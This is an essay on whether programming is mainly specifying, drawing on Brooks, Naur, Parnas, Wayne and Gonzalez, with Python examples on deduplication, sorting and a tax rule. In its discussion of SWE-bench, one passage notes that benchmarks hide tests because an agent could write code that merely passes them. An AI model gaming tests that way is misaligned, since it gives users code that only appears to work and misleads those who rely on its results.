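# Is the skill of programming in specifying problems rather than writing code, and what does that mean for automating software work?

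## What does it mean to say that programming is specifying?

Computer programming is getting a computer to do what people want. Part of it is writing code, the instructions that the machine carries out, in a language such as Python or Java. The rest is deciding which cases the program has to handle, what should happen in each, and how to divide the job into pieces that people can build one at a time. Many programmers have long held that making these decisions is harder than writing the code. The computer scientists Frederick Brooks and Peter Naur each published a version of this view in the mid-1980s.

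For decades, the view that programming is specifying mattered mainly to people who taught or managed programmers. It matters to many more people now that language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, write much of the world's new code. Developers often respond with the old view, arguing that writing code was never the hard part, so the models have taken over the easy part and left the job mostly intact. Whether this is a good answer depends on what specifying includes and what exactly people are claiming about it.

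### From a wish to a running program

Suppose a public library wants to remind people about overdue books. A developer would need more detail than that to build a program, and would first find the requirements, mostly by talking to the people the program will affect. They would need to know, for example, whether a book due on a Sunday, when the library is closed, is late on Monday, and whether a nine-year-old's reminder goes to the child or to a parent.

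The answers go into a specification, a statement of what the program must do. It can take any form, such as a sentence, a set of tests or a mathematical formula. For the library, it might be "On the first opening day after a due date, send each borrower one email that lists everything overdue." A formal specification is written in a notation with an exact meaning, so that a machine can check a program against it.

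The next step is decomposition, which means dividing a problem into parts that developers can build separately and that still work together. In the library's program, one part might read the loans from a database, another pick out the late ones, and a third write and send the emails. The developer also has to decide what data the parts pass to each other and in what format. Two parts that each work alone will fail together if one stores dates with the day first and the other reads them with the month first. The implementation is the code that makes a computer do what the specification describes. The coding share is the fraction of a developer's working time spent writing that code.

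Verification is checking that a program meets its specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) sorts the methods by how many inputs they cover. Testing covers a finite number of inputs. Checks built into the running program cover each input as it arrives, but catch an error only when it happens. A proof covers every input, but it needs a formal specification. For the library, one test might check that a loan due yesterday and still out today produces one email. Developers keep a collection of such tests, called a test suite, beside the code and run it again after every change.

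When the library starts lending laptops by the hour, somebody has to change the program, quite possibly somebody who did not write it. Most software work is maintenance of this kind, as Lahiri points out, and the existing code and tests are then part of what the developer must respect.

Real projects seldom run in this order. Halfway through writing the email code, a developer discovers that some borrowers never gave an address and has to ask the librarians what to do about them. For this reason, people who say that programming is specifying usually use "specifying" broadly, to include the conversations with the librarians and the decomposition as well as the sentence that comes out of them.

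In a large organisation with old software, even a tiny request can require a great deal of specifying. Waldek Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, gives the example of adding a button. The developer first has to find out which team and service own that function, whether an existing interface already does the job, why nobody built the button before, what security rules apply and how the change will affect the systems that depend on this one. Hardly any of these questions concern code. Mastykarz, who works at Microsoft, divides software engineering into four layers: the business objective, product design, solution design and implementation. He thinks that models have become very good only at implementation.

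Language models that write code now mostly work as coding agents, which can read and edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat these steps until they judge a task finished. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts such tools with chatbots, which reply in a conversation and leave the user to carry out the work. With an agent, the developer types a request, waits for minutes or hours, and then reviews the result. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Programming*, uses that term only when developers examine the code, and calls accepting it unread "vibe coding".

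Researchers commonly score agents with test suites. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own AI use, describes a standard example, SWE-bench. The model gets a real open-source project and a real bug report, and must fix the bug so that the project's own tests pass. Evaluations like this usually hide the tests from the agent while it works, because an agent that could read them might write code that does little except pass them. Scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. So when somebody has already found the problem and written the tests, models can very often write the code, and people who think programming is specifying mostly accept this.

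### Removing duplicates from a list

In an example from Lahiri, a user asks a model to write a program: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], the program could keep one copy of every number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both readings are sensible. A shop tidying its mailing list wants one copy of each address, while an exam office that finds the same candidate number on two scripts may want to set both aside.

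A model typically returns this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function makes a dictionary with the numbers as its keys. A dictionary cannot hold the same key twice, so the second 2 disappears, and the function turns the remaining keys into a list, [1,2,3,4]. The code is short and correct for the shop, but it is wrong for the exam office, where it also runs without an error or any other sign of a problem.

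Lahiri calls this trouble the intent gap, the difference between what a user means and what the resulting program does. More skill at writing Python would not have helped here, because the gap came from an underspecified task, one whose instructions leave out something needed to tell a right result from a wrong one.

A postcondition would help. This is a statement that must be true of a function's output whenever the function finishes. Lahiri writes one in two lines for the user who wanted repeated numbers removed altogether. In Python, the word "assert" stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false.

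```python
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

This line requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the original list. The answer [1,2,3,4] fails, because 2 occurs twice in the original. An empty list would pass, though, so another line has to require that nothing is missing:

```python
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

Together the lines accept [1,3,4] and reject [1,2,3,4]. They also determine whether any other list is acceptable, whereas a test would check only one list. They don't specify how to compute the result.

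The two lines still allow more than one answer. The list [4,3,1] passes because neither line concerns order. The list [1,1,3,4] also passes, even though the function is supposed to remove duplicates. A careful author would add a condition against repeats and, if order matters to the user, another for order.

This example illustrates the argument that specifying matters. The implementation took one line, but choosing between the readings required knowing what the user wanted. Writing that choice down exactly took more code than the program and still left two gaps. The example is a toy, though. A colleague at the next desk would have cleared up the main ambiguity with one question, and a model can draft postconditions too, which is the basis of Lahiri's own research programme.

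### Three claims about specifying

The best-known recent statement of the thesis is "The Future of Software Development Is Software Developers", a post of 25 November 2025 by Jason Gorman, a software developer and the founder of Codemanship. Simon Willison (2025), who blogs about programming with language models, brought its central paragraphs to a wider audience a month later. Gorman argues that the hard part of programming is turning loose and contradictory human thinking into something logically exact. He says this was true when programmers punched cards, typed COBOL (a business language dating from around 1960) and assembled windows and buttons in Visual Basic, and is still true when they write prompts for a language model. He expects "knowing exactly what to ask for" to remain the hard part, probably "for many years to come". The practical advice that goes with this is conservative.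 SE Radio's interview *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026) starts from the idea that writing tests first and dividing programs into modules matter more with AI assistance than without it.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Punched cards, COBOL and Visual Basic all needed exact instructions, whereas a language model can take a vague request and choose an interpretation, as it did with the duplicates. It sometimes chooses wrongly, but the older tools couldn't choose at all, so their record is a poor guide to what work language models will leave for people. Mastykarz tells a similar history, in which compilers, higher-level languages and frameworks each automated the most concrete layer of the work, and describes AI as "climbing the abstraction ladder". That history doesn't establish a level of abstraction beyond which automation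 can't go.

People who say that programming is specifying tend to switch between three claims. The first is that specifying takes most of a developer's time, which researchers could check by recording how developers spend their days and calculating the share spent coding. The second is that specifying takes most of the skill, meaning that beginners lack it and good developers do it better than mediocre ones. The time spent doesn't settle this, because specifying could take an hour a week and still require the most skill, or fill every afternoon and require little. The third is that specifying cannot be automated, and the relevant evidence comes from giving models vague tasks and seeing what they do.

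Set out in steps, the reassuring argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A useful program requires someone or something to settle exactly what it must do and how to divide the problem.
2. Settling this takes most of a developer's time.
3. Settling this takes most of a developer's skill.
4. Language models can write the code once all this is settled.
5. Therefore language models cannot fully automate developers, and most of developers' value is safe.

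Even if specifying takes most of a programmer's time and skill, it doesn't follow that software work can't be automated. It follows only that a model that could do nothing but write code would leave most of the work undone. The conclusion also requires that language models cannot settle what a program must do, which is the claim that specifying cannot be automated. With that premise, the facts about time and skill are unnecessary. If models cannot specify, a person must, even if it takes five minutes a day and little talent. But the time and talent that specifying takes a person won't prevent its automation if models can do it.

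Machines can take over work that requires a lot of human time or skill. Before electronic computers, observatories employed people to do arithmetic all day, and machines now do all of it. Chess at a high level takes rare skill, and programs play it better than any human. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In April 2026 the best model made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance, so the exercise isn't evidence that models can choose goals, but it does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

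A better reason than difficulty to think that specifying resists automation is that only the user knows what the user wants. Lahiri makes this point about checking. Code can be tested against a specification, but the only final authority on the specification is the person whose wish it records. No model, however capable, can tell which reading of "remove duplicates" a stranger had in mind if nothing in the request or its context indicates it. This seems right, but it is a reason to keep the user in the process, not necessarily the developer. A model could show the exam office both lists and ask which one it meant, much as a developer would. Whether models notice that they need to ask has to be tested by experiment.

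Automation is also a matter of degree. Anthropic distinguishes between tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button, goals that leave the method open, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and decisions about what a team should build next quarter. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is unsure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before. That figure may be too high, because another copy of Claude judged the successes and the users were Anthropic's own staff, who are presumably better than most people at making requests. Even if the true rate is much lower, models are already doing some of what Gorman calls the hard part. Anthropic still sees a large gap between its models and people in choosing goals.

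### Where things stand in late 2026

The question is pressing because AI now writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with developers reviewing the result. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share for the whole industry is unmeasured, but cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

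The same companies describe a much smaller role for AI in deciding what to do. By Anthropic's own figure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, as Campbell reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). That figure doesn't measure lines of code, so the gap between 26% and 80% is only suggestive, but 26% is already a lot for work that supposedly cannot be automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, some components of AI research are becoming automated with humans still involved, but the work as a whole has not sped up significantly. In *Artificial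 Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity across 718 firms without a matching rise in the software those firms produced.

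## Why did Brooks and Naur place the core of programming outside the code?

Frederick Brooks and Peter Naur were answering people who hoped to make software cheap by making code quicker to produce. Brooks thought these people were working on the smaller part of the difficulty, and Naur thought they had misunderstood what programmers produce. Developers now cite both to argue that language models won't replace programmers. But the two arguments have different consequences, and Naur's counts against the idea that the skill of programming lies in writing specifications.

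### Essence and accident

Brooks had run the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. By the 1980s, hardware was getting cheaper much faster than software, and managers wanted an invention that would improve programming as much as the transistor had improved computers. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single technology or management technique would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

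The prediction depends on dividing the difficulty of software into essence and accidents, terms Brooks took from Aristotle. The essence is the difficulty of the problem itself, and the accidents are the difficulties that tools and notation add. Brooks (1995) had to explain in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* that by "accidental" he meant incidental, not a matter of chance. Bennett (2026), in *Let's talk about LLMs*, which uses Brooks's argument against AI coding enthusiasts, gives memory management as an example of accidental difficulty. Some programming languages make the programmer reserve memory, keep track of it and release it, while others do all this automatically, so this work can't be part of the problem itself.

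Without the accidents, a program is a set of interlocking concepts: data, the relationships among the data, algorithms, and how functions call one another. In the library's reminder program, these include loans, borrowers, opening days and the rule that connects them. They would be the same in Python and COBOL, and they have to be exact in either. Brooks believed that the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing this set of concepts. He called syntax errors "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

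Brooks names four properties that make the construct hard to build whatever the tools: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility. Software is complex because programmers merge parts that are alike, so a large program has far more different parts than a large building, and those parts affect each other. It has to conform to institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times, often arbitrarily. If the library's database stores dates in an odd format and the city has its own rules about emailing children, no improvement to the reminder program will make those facts simpler. People keep changing successful software because users think of new uses for it and because it outlasts the machines it first ran on. Software is also invisible. A floor plan lets a client see that a door opens into a wall, but a program's flow of control, flow of data and timing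 each need a separate diagram.

Much of the trouble that Brooks traces to complexity and invisibility comes from the limits of human minds: team members misunderstand each other, nobody can keep an overview, and knowledge is lost when a colleague leaves. A model that reads a whole program in a minute may have less of this trouble. Conformity is harder to overcome, because arbitrary facts can't be worked out by reasoning. A person or a model has to look up the city's rules or ask somebody.

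Brooks thought that the essence could be improved, and he recommended buying software instead of building it, showing clients early prototypes, growing programs in small working steps and training great designers. In 1995 he complained that critics had read him as saying there was no hope of attacking the essential difficulties. He had claimed only that removing all the accidents can't make anyone ten times as productive unless they take up more than nine-tenths of the work. He estimated that they took up half or less, but admitted this was just his opinion. So *No Silver Bullet* gives an experienced manager's judgement that specifying and design take most of the time and skill, but it doesn't establish that a machine could never do them.

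Brooks considered artificial intelligence. He thought speech recognition wouldn't help much, because the difficulty lay in "deciding what to say, not saying it". He had more hope for expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules collected from human specialists. Such a system might suggest likely causes of a bug, giving a beginner the benefit of the best programmers' experience. But someone would first have to find experts who knew why they did things and get them to explain their reasons. Language models largely avoided this obstacle by learning from code and text that programmers had already written.

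### Automatic programming, from paper tape to language models

Brooks was more sceptical about "automatic programming", which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting data and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and there are many known methods and explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how anybody could extend this to ordinary software. He also quoted the computer scientist David Parnas (1985), who wrote that the term had only ever been "a euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than the ones people already had.

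The oldest paper on automatic programming that Parnas knew of was one by Saul Gorn from the 1940s. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape by hand, and sometimes corrected a program by patching the tape. Gorn's system would let them write short codes such as CLA while the computer punched the holes. Programmers now call such a tool an assembler, and nobody considers using one to be automatic programming. It automated the punching, but the programmer still had to choose every instruction.

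Compilers, which translate a more readable language into the machine's instructions, took over much of that choice. John Backus led the IBM team that built one for the language FORTRAN. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus wrote that before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine or assembly language and regarded their work as a creative art that needed human inventiveness. Much of their effort went into working around the computers' defects, such as the lack of built-in arithmetic for numbers with a fractional part. Getting a scientific or engineering problem ready for a large computer then typically made up about two-thirds of the total cost. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) hoped that IBM's next large computer could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did. A year later, Backus (1958) presented FORTRAN under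 the title *Automatic Programming*.

With FORTRAN, a scientist could write something close to a formula and the compiler would choose the machine instructions. The scientist still had to pick a method of calculation and set out its steps. Brooks reports that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, and he thought no other advance had done as much.

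Grace Hopper, a mathematician and US Navy officer, did similar work for business. In *The Education of a Computer* (1952), she described the computer as taking over the mathematician's arithmetic, which turned the mathematician into a programmer. Her team built A-0, the first compiler, and then FLOW-MATIC, the first to accept English-language commands and the main predecessor of COBOL, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980). A COBOL programmer could multiply hours by rate in almost those words, but still had to find out what the firm paid for working on a public holiday. Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues recount in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (2023) that people hailed COBOL and FORTRAN as the end of the need for programmers. The software failures of the 1960s and 1970s then convinced the industry that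 it needed more programmers.

Later tools let people leave out the steps. In logic programming languages such as Prolog, popular in the 1980s, a programmer states how the output relates to the input and the computer searches for an answer. Mohammadi and colleagues write that most practical problems didn't fit this form, and most of those that did were too hard for the computer to solve. Fourth-generation languages, tools from the same period for querying databases and producing reports, did better in a narrower area. A manager could ask for overdue accounts by region without explaining how to search the files, but somebody had to know which data the firm kept and what counted as overdue. In the 1990s, people hoped to assemble programs from existing parts. Government agencies set up free libraries of components, but nobody used them, partly because components were so specific that they rarely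 matched what anyone else needed.

The hard part of software work does not always stay with programmers. Brooks noted that people were using spreadsheets and simple database tools for many jobs that would once have required a custom COBOL program, and that many of these users could not write a program. An accountant still had to decide what the spreadsheet should calculate, but no longer needed a programmer. Ready-made software also left buyers with fewer decisions to make. In 1960, the owner of a two-million-dollar computer might pay $250,000 more for a payroll program that suited the firm. Buyers of $50,000 machines in the 1980s couldn't afford that, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit the package.

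Parnas expected the pattern to continue. He argued that if the input to an automatic programming system describes the steps, then writing the input is programming, and if it doesn't, the resulting program will usually be hopelessly slow. The second half of this argument no longer holds for language models, because the librarians can ask for reminders without describing any steps and get code that runs well. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*, a post on a programmer's blog, makes a similar point about Brooks, that he couldn't see how automatic programming might generalise, "but now we can". The post still applies Parnas's remark to spec-driven development, in which developers write a detailed specification for an agent to implement. That seems fair, since writing such a specification can take much of the care that writing a program does.

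Bennett also thinks automatic programming is the closest match in Brooks's paper to language models, and concludes that the models can't bring a tenfold gain. In his own work on web applications, he spends most of his time finding out what people want, breaking the work into pieces, testing prototypes and reviewing. This is a sound objection to anyone who promises a revolution from faster typing, but it depends on the models doing little except remove accidental difficulty. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks at Anthropic suggests that they already do more.

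### Harel's objection

In *Biting the silver bullet*, the computer scientist David Harel (1992) agreed with most of Brooks's and Parnas's specific points but thought their outlook too discouraging. By Brooks's account, Harel complained that *No Silver Bullet* separated essence and accident too sharply, judged each invention in isolation and looked only ten years ahead.

Harel imagined Brooks's paper appearing in 1952 with the same claims, just before decades of enormous improvement. Brooks answered that nobody could have written it then, because accidental difficulties obviously took up a major part of the work. That answer holds only if people in 1952 could tell which difficulties were accidental, and Backus's recollections make this doubtful. Programmers before FORTRAN thought that producing an efficient program required human inventiveness, and then a compiler did much of it. That work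 is easy to call accidental now that the compiler exists. Some work that developers consider essential today may seem so only because no tool has done it yet.

Harel also believed that good diagrams could improve engineers' thinking, which would be progress on the essence. Brooks liked diagrams too, but held that every program needs several and that some aspects of it don't fit any. In Harel's *From Play-In Scenarios to Code* (2001), engineers draw statecharts, which show the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For a lift, an engineer would draw how the doors and the motor respond to each button. Tools such as Statemate and Rhapsody then run the drawings and generate complete code from them. Engineers still relied on guidelines and their own judgement to get from the requirements to the drawings, and Harel proposed ways to automate part of that step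 too.

### Naur and the theory of a program

Naur, a Danish computer scientist who had helped define the language ALGOL 60, was more interested in what happens when people have to change a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main thing programmers produce is knowledge in their own heads, and that the code, documentation and specification are by-products.

Naur calls this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). People have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory until she can see that it applies to both pendulums and planets, and can recognise similar cases. Naur thinks no list of criteria can define this similarity, just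 as none can define what makes two faces or two tunes alike.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that the documents alone don't make possible. She can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world it leaves out. She can justify why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, she can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs. Suppose the library's reminders go out on opening days because the librarians want somebody at the desk when borrowers ring to complain. If the library later takes renewals only through its website, a developer with the theory will see that the reason for waiting has gone. The specification quoted earlier, "On the first opening day after a due date", doesn't include that reason.

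Naur's main evidence is a case involving two groups of programmers. Group A had written a good compiler for one language, and group B had to build one for a slightly larger language on a different computer. B decided to start from A's compiler, and received its annotated code, extensive written discussion of its design, and personal advice from A. When B proposed ways to add the new features, A found that in several major proposals B had ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. B had instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

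With this help B finished its compiler. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without guidance from A. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it for years, and relied on the annotated code and their knowledge of the system. They couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

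From such cases Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may go on running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documents alone, and thinks a new team would usually do better to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. But he allows that a team might revive a program at great expense, with a theory that differs from the original. So it seems impossible to recover the same theory, but a different one might still be good enough to work with.

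Two anecdotes can't prove such a strong claim, and the compiler case can be read another way. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics suggests that B had the same information as A, and that B's problem was not knowing which parts mattered. If so, reading was not enough for B, but better documents might have helped. The essay argues that code and documents do pass on part of a theory, and that their writers could do far more to point newcomers to the important parts.

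### If the theory cannot be written down

With enough care, Brooks's construct could in principle be written down in a document that another programmer, or a machine, could turn into code. The construct is abstract but exact, and in 1995 he described a system's complexity as countless details that somebody must specify one by one or by a general rule. This makes Brooks the natural source for people who say that the skill lies in specifying.

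Naur explicitly lists specifications among the things that are secondary to the theory. In his view, a developer who gives strangers a perfect specification has given them only a by-product of that theory. They might build exactly what it describes and still be unable to change the program sensibly a year later. If Naur is right, the skill is in understanding the library's affairs and the program together, rather than in writing specifications or code. That understanding lets someone write a good specification today and see next year why it no longer fits.

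The difference also changes what counts as successful automation. For Brooks, a program that meets a correct specification is a success whoever or whatever wrote it, while for Naur, agent-written code that nobody understands is already dead, even if it passes every test. Naur notes that a programmer can usually make a given change in many correct ways, only some of which fit the program's theory. Tests of behaviour don't distinguish between them, so benchmarks like SWE-bench can score a clumsy patch as highly as an elegant one.

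### Can an agent hold a theory?

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, uses Naur to argue that language models can't replace programmers. Models train on the text that programmers leave behind, but people acquire theories by doing the work, and "LLMs do not do the work". A model that answers questions about a program therefore only appears to have a theory of it. Models could replace programmers only if they could build theories in Ryle's sense or if Naur were wrong about programming, and Dave expects neither to be true.

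The argument applies better to a model that has only read code than to a coding agent, whose rounds of testing and repair look much like doing the work. Ryle's work also fits Dave's argument awkwardly, because *The Concept of Mind* attacks the idea that intelligence is a hidden inner process behind what people do, and explains having a theory largely in terms of abilities. If an agent could reliably explain a program, justify its parts and place changes well, Ryle's account would give little support to the charge that it only appeared to have the theory.

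In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke accepts Naur's view of programming but thinks agents do build theories. Their logs show them forming a hypothesis about how a system works, testing it and revising it. When debugging, he often races one or more agents, and sometimes they win. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million lines of code without a theory. He doesn't care whether the theory is "real" or a synthetic equivalent, as long as the answers are right. He admits that agents might instead be matching patterns from their training data, or building small local theories that fail when too many accumulate.

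His own routine gives Naur some support. He runs two or three agents at once and rejects about 80% of their work after a glance because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system. He checks the rest carefully and submits about half of it, or a tenth of what the agents produce. These figures are one engineer's estimate, but he does for the agents what group A did for group B. codepoetics draws the same comparison, saying that models make destructive guesses, as group B did, when nobody points them to what matters, but that they are unusually good at following the traces of a theory through existing code.

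Goedecke thinks agents' bigger weakness is memory. An agent has to rebuild its theory every time it starts, using only the code and some notes, which Naur called impossible. Agents now do this routinely and often make working changes afterwards, so the strict version of Naur's claim looks wrong. It is harder to tell from any single fix whether their changes keep a program healthy over ten years, as A's advice might have done for the compiler. A fair test would have agents make a long series of changes to one program and measure whether each change became harder than the last.

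Naur tied theories to human beings because he thought nobody could write down the similarities on which they depend. Faces were one case he gave. Neural networks have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without being given a list of criteria. So Naur may have been right that no document can carry the theory of a program but wrong that only a person can hold it. Goedecke expects the next big advance to let agents keep their theories for longer, perhaps by adjusting their own weights (the numbers set by training) or by working for weeks in a single session. Until then, a developer who stays with a program for years keeps a theory of it that an agent loses at the end of each session.

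## Is a sufficiently detailed specification already a program?

Naur thought that no document could contain everything a programmer knows about a program. A different objection appears in a comic strip popular among programmers. One character looks forward to the day when people will write a precise specification and have the program generated from it. A programmer replies that a specification that precise is already called code. If the programmer is right, building software from documents saves little work, because whoever writes a good enough document has already done the programming.

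### The Symphony document

Gabriella Gonzalez (2026), in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, applies the comic's point to a real document. OpenAI publishes Symphony, a program that hands tasks to coding agents and keeps track of them. It comes with a long specification, mostly in English, which OpenAI invites people to give to their own agent to build Symphony in any programming language.

Gonzalez found that much of the document is effectively code. One part lists the fields of a data record with their types. Another gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum) milliseconds. A section of "reference algorithms" is pseudocode. She thinks this is unavoidable, because a document that reliably produces a working program has to settle everything the program depends on, and people who try to do that in English end up writing something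 very like code. The engineers still need the same precision, so a company saves no labour by having them write specifications for agents.

She also rejects the idea that writing a specification makes people think harder. It used to, she argues, because people wrote specifications to look at a project critically before they started coding. A company that adopts them to deliver faster has no patience for this. The Symphony document reads to her like the hurried work of an AI.

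When she accepted OpenAI's invitation and had Claude Code build Symphony in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the test task of creating an empty repository. One failed build doesn't show whether the document or the agent was at fault, and agents have improved since March 2026. Her other example, the file format YAML, counts against her main claim. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and tests for conformity, yet most programs that read it don't fully follow the specification. If a detailed specification were already a program, programmers couldn't make these mistakes when implementing it.

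The Symphony document is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, written in Elixir, and Gonzalez takes this to mean that the document is already long. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*, which advertises a tool for generating code from plain English, presents nearly the same ratio as a selling point. It claims that specifications are typically five to ten times shorter than the code, because code is full of details that "go without saying for humans". This is a vendor's claim about a product in early testing. The two sides seem to agree on the rough numbers, but they disagree about whether the other five-sixths of the code contains decisions that a person needed to make.

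### Specifications as sets of programs

Hillel Wayne replies to the same comic in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. He argues that a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that would satisfy it, while code is one member of that set. The specification and the code are therefore different things whenever more than one program would satisfy the specification.

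Suppose a businessperson asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. The set of programs that do this includes phone apps, websites and terminal commands. If she adds that it should be a text box on a website, the set shrinks, though it still includes pages that multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne says that a specification T refines another specification S when every program that satisfies T also satisfies S, or P(T) ⊆ P(S), where P(S) is the set of programs that satisfy S.

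A specification is sufficient, and needs no more refining, when the user would be happy with any program that satisfies it. In set notation, S is sufficient when P(S) ⊆ A, where P(S) is the set of programs that satisfy S and A is the set she would accept. Sufficiency depends on the user as much as on the text. For a marathon of 26.2 miles, multiplying by 1.6 to get kilometres gives a distance more than 200 metres shorter than multiplying by 1.609 does. A runner would object to that but a tourist planning a drive would not, so the same request to convert miles to kilometres can be sufficient for the tourist and insufficient for the runner.

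Wayne limits the set to reasonable programs made in good faith, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. This concession matters because nobody lists everything a program must not do, so even a careful specification relies on whoever implements it to use common sense.

The same code that a machine runs as a program can also serve as a specification for judging other programs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an agent receives an existing function, writes a faster one and proves that the two give the same results on every input. The old function is the specification, which any equivalent program would satisfy.

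I think the definition refutes the comic's literal claim but weakens Gonzalez's claim about labour much less. A specification may allow a million programs and still take as long to write as any of them. Wayne himself thinks programmers are still needed, because writing exact specifications usually means using a formal language, and non-programmers have rarely managed this. He counts test suites among these languages and cites Cucumber, which was meant to let business people write formal specifications, as a failed attempt.

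### A sort and a tax rule

How much shorter a specification is than its program depends on the problem. Sorting a list of numbers is a favourable case. The output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers with none added or lost. In Python, two lines check this:

```python
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
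```

The first compares each number with the next, and the second counts how often each number occurs before and after. Neither gives any hint of how to sort. One well-known method, merge sort, cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers:

```python
def merge_sort(numbers):
    if len(numbers) < 2:
        return numbers
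    middle = len(numbers) // 2
    left = merge_sort(numbers[:middle])
    right = merge_sort(numbers[middle:])
    merged = []
    while left and right:
        merged.append(left.pop(0) if left[0] <= right[0] else right.pop(0))
    return merged + left + right
```

Now take an invented tax rule. "The first 12,000 of income is tax-free. The next 38,000 is taxed at 20% and the rest at 40%. People over 66 get another 1,500 tax-free if their income is 30,000 or less." The program is hardly longer than the rule:

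```python
def tax(income, age):
    allowance = 12000
    if age > 66 and income <= 30000:
        allowance += 1500
    basic = min(max(income - allowance, 0), 38000)
    higher = max(income - allowance - 38000, 0)
    return 0.20 * basic + 0.40 * higher
```

All seven numbers and every condition in the rule reappear in the code. The programmer does not have to work out a method, because the rule already gives the steps. The rule also determines results that the people who wrote it may not have noticed, such as a pensioner paying about 300 more in tax when their income rises from 30,000 to 30,001.

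Gonzalez is nearly right about the tax rule but wrong about the sort. Most commercial software is probably closer to the tax rule, since it consists largely of prices, permissions, deadlines and exceptions set by some institution. Brooks called this kind of arbitrary detail conformity. Clever notation won't shorten these details much, although a developer can leave some out if the reader already knows them.

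### Specifications that cannot run

Computer scientists argued over a similar question long before language models. Some wanted formal specification languages that a computer could run directly, so that users could try out a system before anyone built it. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against requiring these languages to be executable. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarizes their view that a specification should state the properties a system must have, without the details of an algorithm. A specification that runs may tempt programmers to copy its structure. It may also produce only one result where several would be right.

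The halting problem shows that a specification can be completely precise without being a program or leading to one. The task is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever finish. That sentence specifies the task exactly, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it. In Wayne's terms, the set of programs that meet the specification is empty.

Fuchs answered that many of Hayes and Jones's other examples could run if written in a logic language similar to Prolog. His version of sorting requires little more than that the output be an ordered permutation of the input. The computer generates arrangements of the input until it finds one that is in order. This works, but a list of twenty different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, while merge sort needs fewer than a hundred comparisons to sort it. Fuchs showed how to speed up the search by checking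 the order after every few numbers, so that the computer abandons a bad arrangement early. If two records have the same key, his version returns both possible orders, since both are correct.

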